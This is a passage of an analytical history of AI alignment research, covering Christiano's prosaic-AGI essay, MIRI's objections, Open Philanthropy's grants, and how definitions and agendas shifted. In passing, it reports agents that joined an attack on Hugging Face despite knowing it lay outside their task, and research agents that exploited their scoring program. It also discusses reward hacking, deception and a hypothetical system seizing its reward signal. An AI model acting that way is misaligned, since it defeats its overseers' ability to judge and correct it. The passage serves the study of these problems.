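Christiano borrows the term "shovel-ready" from construction, where it describes a project that workers could start at once. In 2016 a programmer could write a program that might do superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning. No alignment proposal had reached that stage. Anyone could suggest that a machine should work out what its owners want and help them get it, but they would have needed good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

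He did not expect this gap to close by itself. Engineers building prosaic AGI would learn which approach worked, fill in many details of its design and collect experimental data. He allowed that having the system might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But he thought it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the solution, since by definition nobody would have discovered anything fundamental about intelligence along the way. So people who say meaningful work is impossible until the system exists should worry that it may still be impossible then.

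The same reasoning suggests that researchers lose little by starting early. The alignment proposals of 2016 hardly depended on details that builders would settle later, such as a network's architecture or the exact method for adjusting its weights. Christiano concluded that the problem was nearly as tractable then as it would be once prosaic AGI existed.

This argument is persuasive when researchers lack details about a future system's design, but less so when current systems lack the abilities that researchers need to study. Researchers can experiment on a capable system as well as learn how it is designed. Christiano made a similar point in 2018, when he told 80,000 Hours that training AI through debate was held back because systems were not yet sophisticated enough to hold interesting debates. One option was to wait until they improved. Researchers could study the theory or hold debates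 between people in the meantime, but part of the work required better AI.

He also argues that if alignment is very easy, researchers should be able to solve it quickly now and move on. This leaves a related gap, because it might be hard to align a system that is given only its score and much easier to align one that already understands ordinary language. Early work would then produce little, and the later system would make much of it unnecessary.

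### The most that waiting could gain

Even if each possible design needed completely different alignment work, Christiano argued, there is a limit to how much researchers would gain by knowing the design in advance. Suppose work on the wrong design is worthless. A researcher who chooses the likeliest design has probability p_max of having chosen correctly, where p_max is that design's probability. A researcher who knows the design is certain to choose correctly. The gain in expected useful work is therefore at most

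1 / p_max

With four equally likely designs, p_max is 0.25 and the gain is fourfold. With three designs whose probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the gain is twofold.

By this bound, if a team spends ten years on one of four equally likely designs, its expected output equals two and a half years of work with full knowledge. A team that waits until the design is clear, and then has only one year before people put the system to dangerous use, gets one year of such work. Waiting is better only if it leaves more than two and a half years to work, or if the finished system makes the team much more productive.

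A commenter on the essay suggested that the formula should use the least likely possibility. If a field divided its effort among the three designs above in proportion to their probabilities, it would spend 20% on the least likely design. If that design turned out to be right, a field that had known in advance could have spent five times as much effort on it. Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first extra unit of effort, which should go to the most likely design, although an unlucky researcher might achieve far less than one who had known what to work on. The commenter accepted this for one person but pointed out that a group would work on several designs to reduce its risk.

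Both calculations are right. The factor of five is the worst-case loss for a field that divides its effort, while Christiano's factor of two concerns the average. A field that divides its effort in proportion to each design's probability does worse than his figure even on average. The expected share of its work that goes to the right design is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%, so knowing the design would multiply its useful effort by about 2.6. But the field could always put everything into the most likely design. The division of effort with the best average result must do at least that well, so his bound of two holds.

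The bound is weaker when there are many candidates. With a hundred equally likely designs, the factor would be 100, and it might make sense to wait. Christiano answers that the details most likely to be critical are large architectural choices, and there are far fewer of those. The bound also assumes that the list includes the right design, which is reasonable for prosaic AGI because the definition rules out fundamental surprises. The bound leaves out the gain from experimenting on the finished system, so it is not enough to decide whether to start early.

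### From a 10% chance to the largest focus

Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people would build prosaic AGI. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required someone to understand how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way AGI might work, could easily have given 10–20% to the same group of methods, so planning for them then would not have been a waste of effort.

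In 2018 he gave 80,000 Hours a further argument, from evolution. Evolution, like machine learning, is a search guided by a score, and it produced human intelligence by varying genomes and keeping the ones that did best. By a crude comparison, machine-learning experiments scaled up by a factor of about 10²⁰ would certainly produce general intelligence. The practical question is how far better methods and cheaper computers can reduce that factor.

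One objection is that evolution may almost never produce intelligence, and that people would naturally live on a planet where it did. Christiano replied, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, that octopuses are fairly intelligent and that their last common ancestor with people was a simple worm. It would be a strange coincidence for intelligence to evolve in both lines on one planet if every step after the worm were extremely unlikely. He was more concerned about the difficulty of finding traits that work over long periods. A good form of curiosity may prove useful only over a lifetime, so a search for it might have to simulate a great many lifetimes.

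Christiano gave two further reasons for making prosaic AGI the field's largest focus, since a 10% chance alone seems too little to justify that. One is timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because returns diminish as more people work on the problem. He also thought that early AI was much more likely to be prosaic, since there would be less time for a fundamental new idea to emerge.

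Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives within 15 years, and that it is prosaic with probability 50% if it comes early and 10% if it comes late:

| | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Importance of an hour's work | 10 | 1 |
| Probability × importance | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Part of that from prosaic AI | 1.0 | 0.08 |

The unweighted probability of prosaic AI is 18%. Weighted by importance, its share is 39% (1.08 out of 2.8) if early work is ten times as important, and 27% if early work is only three times as important. The tenfold figure is a guess from simple rules of thumb, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value.

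The other reason is that the work may carry over even if AGI requires some new idea, because its builders will probably also use familiar techniques and have to deal with any problems those techniques cause. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he would not regret even alignment research from the 1960s on expert systems, programs that reason from large collections of hand-written rules and facts, because many of the philosophical difficulties would have been the same and the researchers would have gained practice. This is a generous view of research on systems that never became powerful AI, since practice is worth less if there are very few researchers and something else needs their attention.

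These figures support giving prosaic AGI a large share of research effort, but not necessarily the largest. The right share also depends on what else researchers could work on, how likely their work is to succeed and how many other people are already doing it. Christiano said in 2018 that basically nobody was trying to write down what an aligned AI might look like, which strengthened his case. Once companies had their own reasons to do such work, an extra researcher would add less to it.

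### MIRI's objection

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that prosaic AGI would probably be impossible to align. They thought the most likely way to build an aligned system was to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that people who built AGI without that understanding would be in serious trouble. If they were right, research on prosaic alignment would improve methods that could never work.

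Taylor later tried to list the intuitions behind each side, after many conversations with both. She illustrates MIRI's with minimax, an idealised way of playing a game in which you choose the move that leaves you best off after your opponent's best replies. A person can explain the moves of a program that approximates minimax, because the same reasoning would lead them to choose those moves. If a neural network learns to predict whether mathematical statements are true, by contrast, people still can't explain how to reason under logical uncertainty, because whatever method the network uses is hidden inside it. On this view, it would be odd to be confident that a powerful system is aligned without being able to explain its behaviour as one can with minimax.

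Taylor describes an intuition behind Christiano's position that a technical problem usually either has a solution or is impossible for a good reason. For example, statisticians cannot guarantee that a learned rule will still work after a large distributional shift, and they can explain why. As in the tank parable, two rules may fit all the training data equally well but disagree about new cases. A researcher can therefore make progress by alternating between proposing solutions and looking for reasons why a whole class of them must fail. Christiano also suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, in which case the neat explanation MIRI wanted might not exist.

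He answered the objection directly by arguing that to show prosaic AGI cannot be aligned, somebody would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. It is like claiming that nobody can break into a computer system. He thought no existing argument was close to rigorous enough, so it was unwise to be confident. He was not very confident of the opposite either, and told 80,000 Hours that a solution was only somewhat more likely than not.

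Taylor noticed that Christiano's own project had to meet a similar demand. He hoped to take an arbitrary AI technique and turn it into an equally powerful aligned system. Taylor thought that if this was impossible, it was probably because finding one good AI system is far easier than finding a way to convert all the bad ones. A method for aligning a single design would refute the claim that prosaic AGI can never be aligned, but would not meet Christiano's goal if competitors could use a better design that the method didn't cover.

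In the discussion that followed, Christiano accepted that his goal might be achievable for some research programmes and not for others. As a possible counterexample, he described a system that learns a model of how people judge translations and then searches for the translation the model rates highest. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstacle to his most ambitious goal. He expected alignment to add some cost, but wanted that cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the project. For example, if alignment adds $10 million to a $100 million project and $100 million to a $10 billion project, the added cost falls from 10% to 1%.

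In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky makes a more specific complaint. He thought that whenever Christiano answered one of his objections, the answer made another difficulty worse, and he could see no single version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together. This does not prove that no method can work, but a person choosing what to work on may reasonably give up on a project after years without a complete proposal.

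Christiano's other reply was that if the problem is unsolvable, researchers should want to know. In that case, people could not hope to catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. He thought AI researchers would probably need very strong evidence before they seriously considered building AI in some other way. Trying to solve the problem might therefore be valuable even if the attempt failed, because it could show exactly why it failed.

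Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than Christiano or MIRI, doubted that failure would be so informative. He argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason that nobody can build one. Aligned systems may just take longer and cost more for many messy reasons, such as having to represent complicated human values and preserve them through every upgrade. Even if someone proved that one approach fails, its supporters could say that another might work. Christiano replied that it would be enough to show that a particular research programme was dangerous, since its members could then change their approach or agree to other precautions.

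Dai's objection is serious because evidence of high cost is much easier to dispute than a proof. There is still reason to try, but the objection weakens the claim that trying is useful whether or not it succeeds. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports that many of Christiano's disagreements with MIRI were still messy and had not been made precise. By October 2026, nobody had produced a method that most researchers trusted for far more capable systems, or a proof that no such method could exist.

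### Does a trained system aim at its reward?

Alex Turner, who helped develop the attainable-utility penalty, questioned a different part of the essay. Christiano had written that nobody knew how to use RL to carry out human wishes rather than maximise an easily calculated reward. Turner objected that reward is a signal that changes a system's internal processing, not the goal the trained system pursues. A well-chosen series of rewards might therefore, he argued, produce a system that carries out people's wishes even if none of the rewards described them.

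For example, training teaches the program in the five-square corridor to move right. The program might be pursuing the reward, trying to reach the right-hand wall, or just repeating the same move. All three earn the same score, so we can't tell from the score which one training has produced.

Christiano agreed that RL finds behaviour that earns a high reward in training, and that the resulting system need not be trying to earn that reward. But he saw a "huge gap" between saying that rewards affect a system's thinking unpredictably and having a way to use them to carry out human wishes. Turner replied that he agreed if Christiano meant only that people do not yet know how to do this. He had first taken Christiano to mean that no practical way could be found.

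The exchange does not refute the premise, but it makes the example of the profit-maximising company less certain. Turner asked why it mattered that shareholders keep control of the reward signal. If the company is trying to get reward, whoever controls the signal controls what it wants, and the company has a reason to seize it. If training has instead given the company habits that happened to be profitable, control of the signal matters because it lets the owners retrain the company. Those habits could be safer or more dangerous than a desire for profit, and the owners could not tell which from its accounts. Researchers later used the term "inner alignment" for the question of which goal a system acquires in training.

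### Prosaic AGI in 2026

In 2016 Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance, above 10%, of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. At the start of that period, people still dispute whether any system is AGI, but his estimate still looks reasonable. Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours, though METR does not consider that figure robust. The model's developers reached that point with large neural networks and enormous amounts of data and computing power.

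Large language models did not follow quite the route Christiano expected. They first learn to predict text, and developers then train them further with human feedback and RL. Text prediction easily passes the black-box test. The model guesses what comes next in a passage, and training scores the guess against the real text and adjusts the model. The transformer was a new architecture, but it was not a theory of how intelligence works. The discovery that text prediction could teach a machine so much seems closer to the pattern Christiano had already pointed out, in which learning with more data and computing power does better than people expect, than to a new idea about intelligence. A sceptic could disagree on the grounds that nobody expected it.

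He was also partly right about RL. Text prediction mainly teaches a model to continue what people have written, and developers have turned to RL to make models better at tasks such as programming. But he was wrong in 2018 about the order in which abilities would appear. He told 80,000 Hours that AI was probably about as sophisticated as an insect, and that if human-level AI came within 20 years, the most likely warning would be systems that matched lizards or mice. Instead, models learned to write essays and computer programs from human text without first matching a mouse in its natural surroundings.

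This order matters for alignment. The imaginary company starts out knowing nothing about its owners except that they reward profit, whereas a language model can explain why they would object to extortion. Optimists argue that learning from human text gives models a strong tendency towards recognisably good behaviour, and that later RL is unlikely to remove it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on this, since the agents often knew that the attack was outside their task. Understanding what people want greatly helps a system that is trying to do it, but does not by itself make a system try.

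The claim that nobody had a method ready to implement became outdated for many ordinary tasks within a year, when Christiano and others trained agents on human preferences. The method later carried over to language models, whose architecture the researchers could not have known, which is good evidence that useful work was possible in advance. As Christiano had predicted, not knowing such details did little harm. The claim still holds for work that people cannot judge, where no method has comparable support.

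Christiano's claim that the problem was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be later has held up less well. Elasky and colleagues could test debate on difficult programming problems only because models had become good enough to write the solutions and criticise them. Researchers also learned about complex cheating by studying models capable of it. Christiano himself later argued that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous. He thought there was a better than even chance of doing the same for systems that deceive their trainers, if that turned out to be a problem at all.

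Some prominent researchers still doubt that this path leads to human-level AI. In September 2026, Alliancy's article *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* quoted LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as calling large language models "not a viable path" to it. Byrnes also expects human-level AI to come from a different approach, though still a form of machine learning. If either is right, the value of prosaic alignment depends on which of its methods would still work. Training on human judgements would still be possible in any system that learns from a score, but monitoring a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI now relies on to catch misconduct, would be no use with a system that does not reason in words.

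## How definitions, funding and careers changed after 2016

By the end of 2016, someone choosing a project on AI risk could use any of three rules. Two come from a contrast MIRI drew in July 2016. Agent foundations starts with what people understand least, because that probably needs the most work and is most likely to change how researchers see the whole subject. *Concrete Problems* starts with what applies best to present systems. Christiano's essay implied the third, which is to look for techniques that work on known kinds of learning system and would keep working as those systems became more capable.

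### Three rules applied to four projects

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem about logical uncertainty, and so needs a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't been settled. For example, no computer is ever likely to work out the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, but a probability of about 10% that it is a 7 seems sensible. MIRI announced such a method, called logical induction, in September 2016. It sets probabilities like prices in a market, so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's rule favours this project. The project fails the second rule because nobody could try the method on a neural network. It also fails the third, at least for now, because the method is far too slow to run and gives an engineer nothing to change in a real system.

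The second project is a reward predictor trained on human comparisons, like the one used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. It ranks low under MIRI's rule because the training method is ordinary supervised learning, which plenty of people know how to use. It easily passes the second rule. Under the third, it works on known systems but will keep working only as long as people can tell good results from bad ones.

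A detector of unfamiliar inputs also fits the second rule very well. Such a detector might warn a doctor that an X-ray looks unlike anything in the training data. It does better than the reward predictor under the first rule, because MIRI's 2014 agenda included ambiguity identification. But MIRI wanted a learner that notices everything its data leave open, and a statistical detector falls well short of that. Under the third rule, the worry is that a capable system may do harm even on familiar inputs, when the detector would give no warning.

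The last project tests an impact penalty in a gridworld, a simple toy environment. It does well under MIRI's rule because nobody has settled what "impact" means. Amodei and colleagues proposed almost exactly this experiment, although a gridworld barely qualifies as a present-day system. The penalty fails the third rule until somebody shows that it works on large neural networks outside games.

| Project | Starts with what people understand least | Applies to present systems | Works on known learners and survives greater capability |
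|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem on logical uncertainty | Yes | No | No, as it stands |
| Reward predictor | No | Yes | Yes, while people can judge the results |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Partly | Yes | Only against harm that comes from unfamiliarity |
| Impact penalty in a toy world | Yes | Partly | Nobody has shown it |

None of the four clearly passes all three rules, so the choice of rule matters a good deal. It also affects who can do the work. A graduate student in machine learning could build the detector in a few months, publish it at an ordinary conference and use it to get a job. Proving the theorem requires someone willing to spend years on a question few employers recognise.

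A field can in principle use all three rules at once. Taylor and colleagues called both of the other agendas valuable because they expected alignment to need theoretical and applied research. Their own agenda gave more space to entirely new directions than to existing programmes that researchers could build on, which made it harder for outsiders to join. This is a drawback under the second rule but not under the first.

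### How the word "alignment" spread

*Concrete Problems* did much to bring machine-learning researchers into the field, but it does not use the word "alignment". Amodei and colleagues write about "accidents", and note that work to reduce them is often called "AI safety" in public discussion. Open Philanthropy also wrote of "accident risks" when explaining why it was entering the field.

MIRI did much to bring the word "alignment" into machine learning. It put the word in the title of its July 2016 agenda and renamed its 2014 agenda at the same time, to make the similarities and differences between the two clearer. The 2014 agenda had been called "Aligning superintelligence with human interests", which described the whole subject. Its new title began with "Agent foundations", the name of a particular way of working on that subject.

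Christiano took longer to adopt the word "alignment". In February 2016 his blog was still called "AI control", according to the index page *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016). On 19 November, the same day as his essay on prosaic AGI, he published *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016), in which he describes the three as increasingly specific problems. Safety covers all the risks that AI poses. Control means getting a system to try to do the right thing. Value alignment means understanding how to build systems that share human preferences.

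Christiano switched from "control" to "alignment" in 2017, after Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the first term and suggested the second in an email discussion. In April 2018 Christiano published the definition that many researchers now use: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose a household robot buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but she prefers oranges. The robot is aligned under this definition. Knowing her tastes better would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

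The definition excludes much of what Christiano had helped to list in 2016. A robot that shuts its eyes to collect its reward is misaligned. A robot that cleans an office with harsh factory chemicals may be trying to please everyone there without knowing that the chemicals are unsuitable, so it is not necessarily misaligned. Whether a robot that breaks a vase is misaligned depends on whether it didn't care about the vase or didn't see that it would fall. Under this definition, much of the research on distributional shift and safe exploration therefore counts as work on accidents but not on alignment.

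Christiano's definition also differs from MIRI's 2014 definition, under which an aligned system reliably pursues beneficial goals. An AI that faithfully helps a poisoner is aligned with him under Christiano's definition but is not aligned under MIRI's.

Wei Dai objected that MIRI had used "alignment" more broadly before Christiano narrowed it. He thought the new definition left urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems, outside the field's central task. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, liked the definition because it separated a system's motives from its competence. He thought a well-motivated system could make mistakes but was much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Christiano told Dai that it was bad to use a definition to make some research seem less important,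 and that he himself should not have called the excluded problems less urgent. But he still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives, and he doubted that most people used "alignment" as broadly as Dai did.

Researchers never fully agreed on a definition of alignment. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated call for funding proposals, defines it as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is closer to MIRI's meaning than to his own 2018 definition. In a later discussion, *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger defends using the term for the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, but concedes that this conflicts with Stuart Russell's "value alignment" and Christiano's "intent alignment". A claim that alignment research grew after 2016 therefore depends on the definition used. By Christiano's 2018 definition, some of the growth was in neighbouring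 subjects.

### Five papers and a $500,000 grant

Technical safety research was being funded before the three documents appeared. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, joined the panel that reviewed the applications, according to Open Philanthropy's account of the programme.

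Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made AI risk one of its priorities in 2016. The day after *Concrete Problems* appeared, Karnofsky recommended it as a guide to the research his organisation would most like to fund. Open Philanthropy found MIRI much harder to assess.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results of the previous 18 months and received five, all on agent foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and one concerned how a system can reason reliably about programs similar to itself. Two of the funder's technical advisers reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up, and seven professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction, so Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda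 before the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found most of the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one exception. The funder compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

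Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 instead, despite what it called "strong reservations", and explained why it had not refused. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy thought its own assessment might be wrong. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and might again prove useful in ways that were hard to predict. Some of its staff had also started on the machine-learning agenda, which Open Philanthropy had not reviewed in depth because little work on it existed yet. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

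The technical advisers were Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, so the people behind one agenda were helping to judge another. This doesn't show that they judged it unfairly. The outside reviewers were unimpressed too, and Christiano, who had thought about such problems for longer than the other three, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But the funder's preference for machine-learning research came partly from the same people, so it is not independent support for *Concrete Problems*.

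MIRI (2016) described the criticisms as generally reasonable and said that two of the poorly received papers had led directly to logical induction. Its director, Nate Soares, had given those two papers only 8% and 20% chances of impressing the outside reviewers. MIRI had also warned that the reviews would probably be unfavourable whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against the work. But a funder can hardly keep paying for research if nobody outside the organisation can tell when it is succeeding.

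### Dewey's estimate and the renewal

In 2017 Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, published his own view of the part of agent foundations that aims at a complete theory of reasoning and decision-making. He estimated about a 10% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

His first reason was that he had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. The obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power, but it did not seem to have helped with any working system. His second reason was that few AI researchers supported the approach, even among those he thought would be excited by it if it were very promising. He acknowledged that this evidence was weak, because MIRI's decision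 theory had also won few advocates among philosophers, though he believed it was a significant step forward in philosophy.

Dewey's third reason was that he preferred an alternative, drawn largely from Christiano's writing, in which people train a system to reason in ways that they demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued that even a system with only the vaguest understanding of people would know that they would not approve of it killing its user. A rough model of human wishes might therefore be good enough to start with, since it would lead the system to ask before doing anything drastic. Dewey admitted that very little work had tested this idea on systems much more powerful than people.

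Soares replied that basic theory would help with many kinds of failure at once, and that engineers would struggle to improvise it late in a project. He compared the danger to an early-1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of each piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. This is a good example of a small early choice causing lasting problems, but it is weaker support for MIRI's programme, because better engineering practice might have prevented the mistake without new theory.

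Dewey also made an argument that had little to do with whether the theory was correct. He expected most of the value of the funder's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the long-term risks. Agent foundations did less to achieve this because it attracted so few AI researchers. He added that a research direction's popularity could count for much only if the direction was among the most promising available. Funding research on this basis can reinforce itself, since money goes to work that interests machine-learning researchers and then draws more of them in. But Dewey also noted that other funders were likely to neglect MIRI's work, so a grant to MIRI could make more difference, and he favoured supporting at least some of it.

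Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had given logical induction a very positive review. The funder had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. It remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. One critic of MIRI paid $1,000 after losing a bet that the funder's next evaluation would not be more favourable.

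Agent foundations therefore received more money after 2016, but its share of the total probably fell because grants elsewhere were much larger. The Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reposted news item, put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI risk by that October at around $7.5 million. The new Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley, received $5.5 million of this. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, eight times the MIRI renewal. That figure overstates its spending on alignment research, because Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Groups in Montreal and at Stanford and Berkeley also received grants that year for machine-learning safety work.

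Open Philanthropy's advice to newcomers also changed. On a page about fellowships for doctoral students, it said it chose promising alignment topics by imagining powerful AI built with the general methods in use at the time and asking how those methods might fail to produce aligned systems. This is very close to the rule in Christiano's essay. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers provided the example topics.

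### Where the authors went

In 2014, few organizations hired people to work full-time on the alignment of very advanced AI. The best known were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. A few years later, companies that built leading AI systems were hiring for this work, and several people who had co-written *Concrete Problems* ran the teams.

Amodei had moved from Google to OpenAI by September 2016, and he led its early safety research. Christiano did a little of his work on the June paper as an OpenAI contractor. By the time Filan interviewed him in 2021, he had left the team he ran there for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit he founded. Olah led work at OpenAI on understanding what happens inside neural networks, and he and Amodei were among those who left to start Anthropic in 2021. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, where he supervised students who might otherwise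 have been unable to enter the field through an ordinary doctorate.

These jobs changed what a researcher needed to know. Someone joining a team at OpenAI had to be able to train neural networks, and could use the company's models and computers to do it. Open Philanthropy's advisers had considered this arrangement promising in 2016 because their intuition was that safety research does best when closely tied to leading-edge AI research. They had also worried that MIRI, apart from Taylor, had very little practical experience with machine learning.

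Christiano wrote in his call for proposals that he expected to fund topics outside the usual research paradigms of machine learning, or people with unusual backgrounds. But far fewer people entered the field this way than through jobs at laboratories.

### What later agendas kept

Much of the 2016 list reappears in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, the last two of whom also co-wrote the earlier list. The paper divides the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and a fourth area that covers the wider setting in which people use AI, including cyber-defence. Robustness covers much of what used to come under distributional shift. Monitoring includes detecting unfamiliar inputs and searching for hidden functions that somebody has planted in a model. Alignment covers objectives that are hard to specify and proxies that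 break down or have unintended consequences, which continues the earlier work on reward hacking and side effects.

In 2014 alignment was the whole problem, and detecting unfamiliar inputs was at most a small part of it. By 2021 alignment was one of four branches of machine-learning safety, alongside subjects that many researchers would have studied even without concerns about superintelligence.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Shah and colleagues, divides the 2016 category of accidents differently, distinguishing misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its actions will be harmful. By these definitions, the robot with the factory chemicals makes a mistake, while the agents that recognised that attacking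 Hugging Face was outside their task were misaligned. Shah had praised Christiano for making a similar distinction between motives and competence in 2018. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes.

Several of their proposals for addressing misalignment develop the 2016 ideas. They propose "amplified oversight", which means helping people judge work they could not judge unaided, and they also discuss robust training, monitoring and estimates of a system's uncertainty. They assume that AI development will stay within its current paradigm for the foreseeable future. Christiano had proposed working from a similar assumption, though his forecast was far less certain. Proofs about idealised agents, which filled most of the 2014 agenda, have no comparable place in the plan.

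The preference for testable problems is strongest in research done by AI systems. Wen and colleagues' agents could make rapid progress on weak-to-strong training because a program scored each attempt. In an experiment published in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures that people had set for them. Such work is possible when someone has already defined the failure and decided how to measure improvement. It is useful for known problems in current models, and automation could make it very cheap.

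Under its 2014 rule, MIRI would have excluded such tasks for that reason, since researchers were to leave aside whatever they could safely hand over to earlier AI systems. The two positions are compatible if the automated work frees people to study the problems that have no score, but they conflict if funders and employers come to judge alignment research mainly by the scores. Wen's agents found ways to exploit the scoring program, which is another reason not to treat the score as the goal.

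### What caused the change?

The 2016 agendas are the most visible cause of these changes, and they certainly affected the vocabulary. Researchers still use the terms "scalable oversight" and "reward hacking", though some now use the first in a different sense. *Concrete Problems* also gave sceptical colleagues a respectable way to discuss the subject. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's communication style had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. *Concrete Problems*, which came from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI and used a cleaning robot as its example, did not have that disadvantage.

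The order of events suggests that the 2016 agendas organised and publicised a change that had already begun, which counts against giving them most of the credit for it. Steinhardt and Christiano had both published informal writing on AI safety by 2015. The Future of Life Institute had already awarded its grants when *Concrete Problems* came out, and MIRI had announced its turn towards machine learning seven weeks earlier, citing recent progress in neural networks.

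The later history of the problems listed in *Concrete Problems* also suggests that the list did not determine what people worked on. Penalties for side effects were the paper's first topic, yet they remain a small specialty tested mostly in games. Transparency, meaning research on what happens inside complicated models, appears only near the end, in a list of related problems such as privacy and fairness, but has since become one of the largest parts of alignment research.

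The success of deep learning explains this pattern better. As neural networks became powerful and commercially important, their failures became easier to study and more expensive, and a theory of idealised agents offered little immediate help with them. Deep learning also influenced funding, because the advisers' doubts about agent foundations were strongest if deep learning led to transformative AI soon. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because many researchers used neural networks without being interested in alignment, so somebody had to connect the two.

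The connection depended on very few people. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei met MIRI to discuss its strategy in 2013. By 2017 members of this group had written the best-known research agenda, advised the main new funder, reviewed MIRI's papers and led research at a laboratory that the funder supported. When the same people's views shape the documents, grants and hiring, all three change together, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered most. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the funder's new priority, the June paper, the growth of OpenAI's safety work and the launch of the Berkeley centre all under 2016.

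Better evidence could separate these causes to some extent. If the documents had an effect, research on the five listed problems should have grown faster than research on similar unlisted ones. Transparency is only one counterexample, so a proper test would count papers on many topics before and after June 2016, allowing for the chance that researchers relabeled existing work. To test the effect of the grants, one could compare the Future of Life Institute's successful applicants with those it narrowly rejected. If the rejected researchers went on to do just as much safety work, the grants changed less than their size suggests.

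To isolate the effect of deep learning, researchers could check whether groups with no ties to the funder or the authors, such as laboratories in China, took up the same problems once their own models began to show them. The influence of personal connections is harder to measure because it may work through all the other causes. Hiring records and interviews could at least show how many early members of the laboratory teams were hired through people they already knew, and how many had read one of the 2016 documents before joining. Until someone collects such evidence, the most reasonable judgement is that deep learning made some turn towards neural networks very likely, while the documents, the money and a few well-connected researchers had more influence over how soon it came and which problems people called alignment.

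## Problems the machine-learning framing missed or postponed

Researchers who chose problems that applied to the systems of 2016 were likely to miss problems those systems did not yet have. Deception is the clearest example. *Concrete Problems* mentions it only in passing, whereas MIRI had made it central to its argument in 2014. MIRI also treated the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about as a basic problem, while *Concrete Problems* includes it only as one of six causes of reward hacking. Machine-learning experiments, however, measured errors in human judgement that MIRI's agendas had barely described. The risk that a system trained on one goal can acquire a different one is hard to find in any of the 2016 documents.

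### How training can produce a second goal

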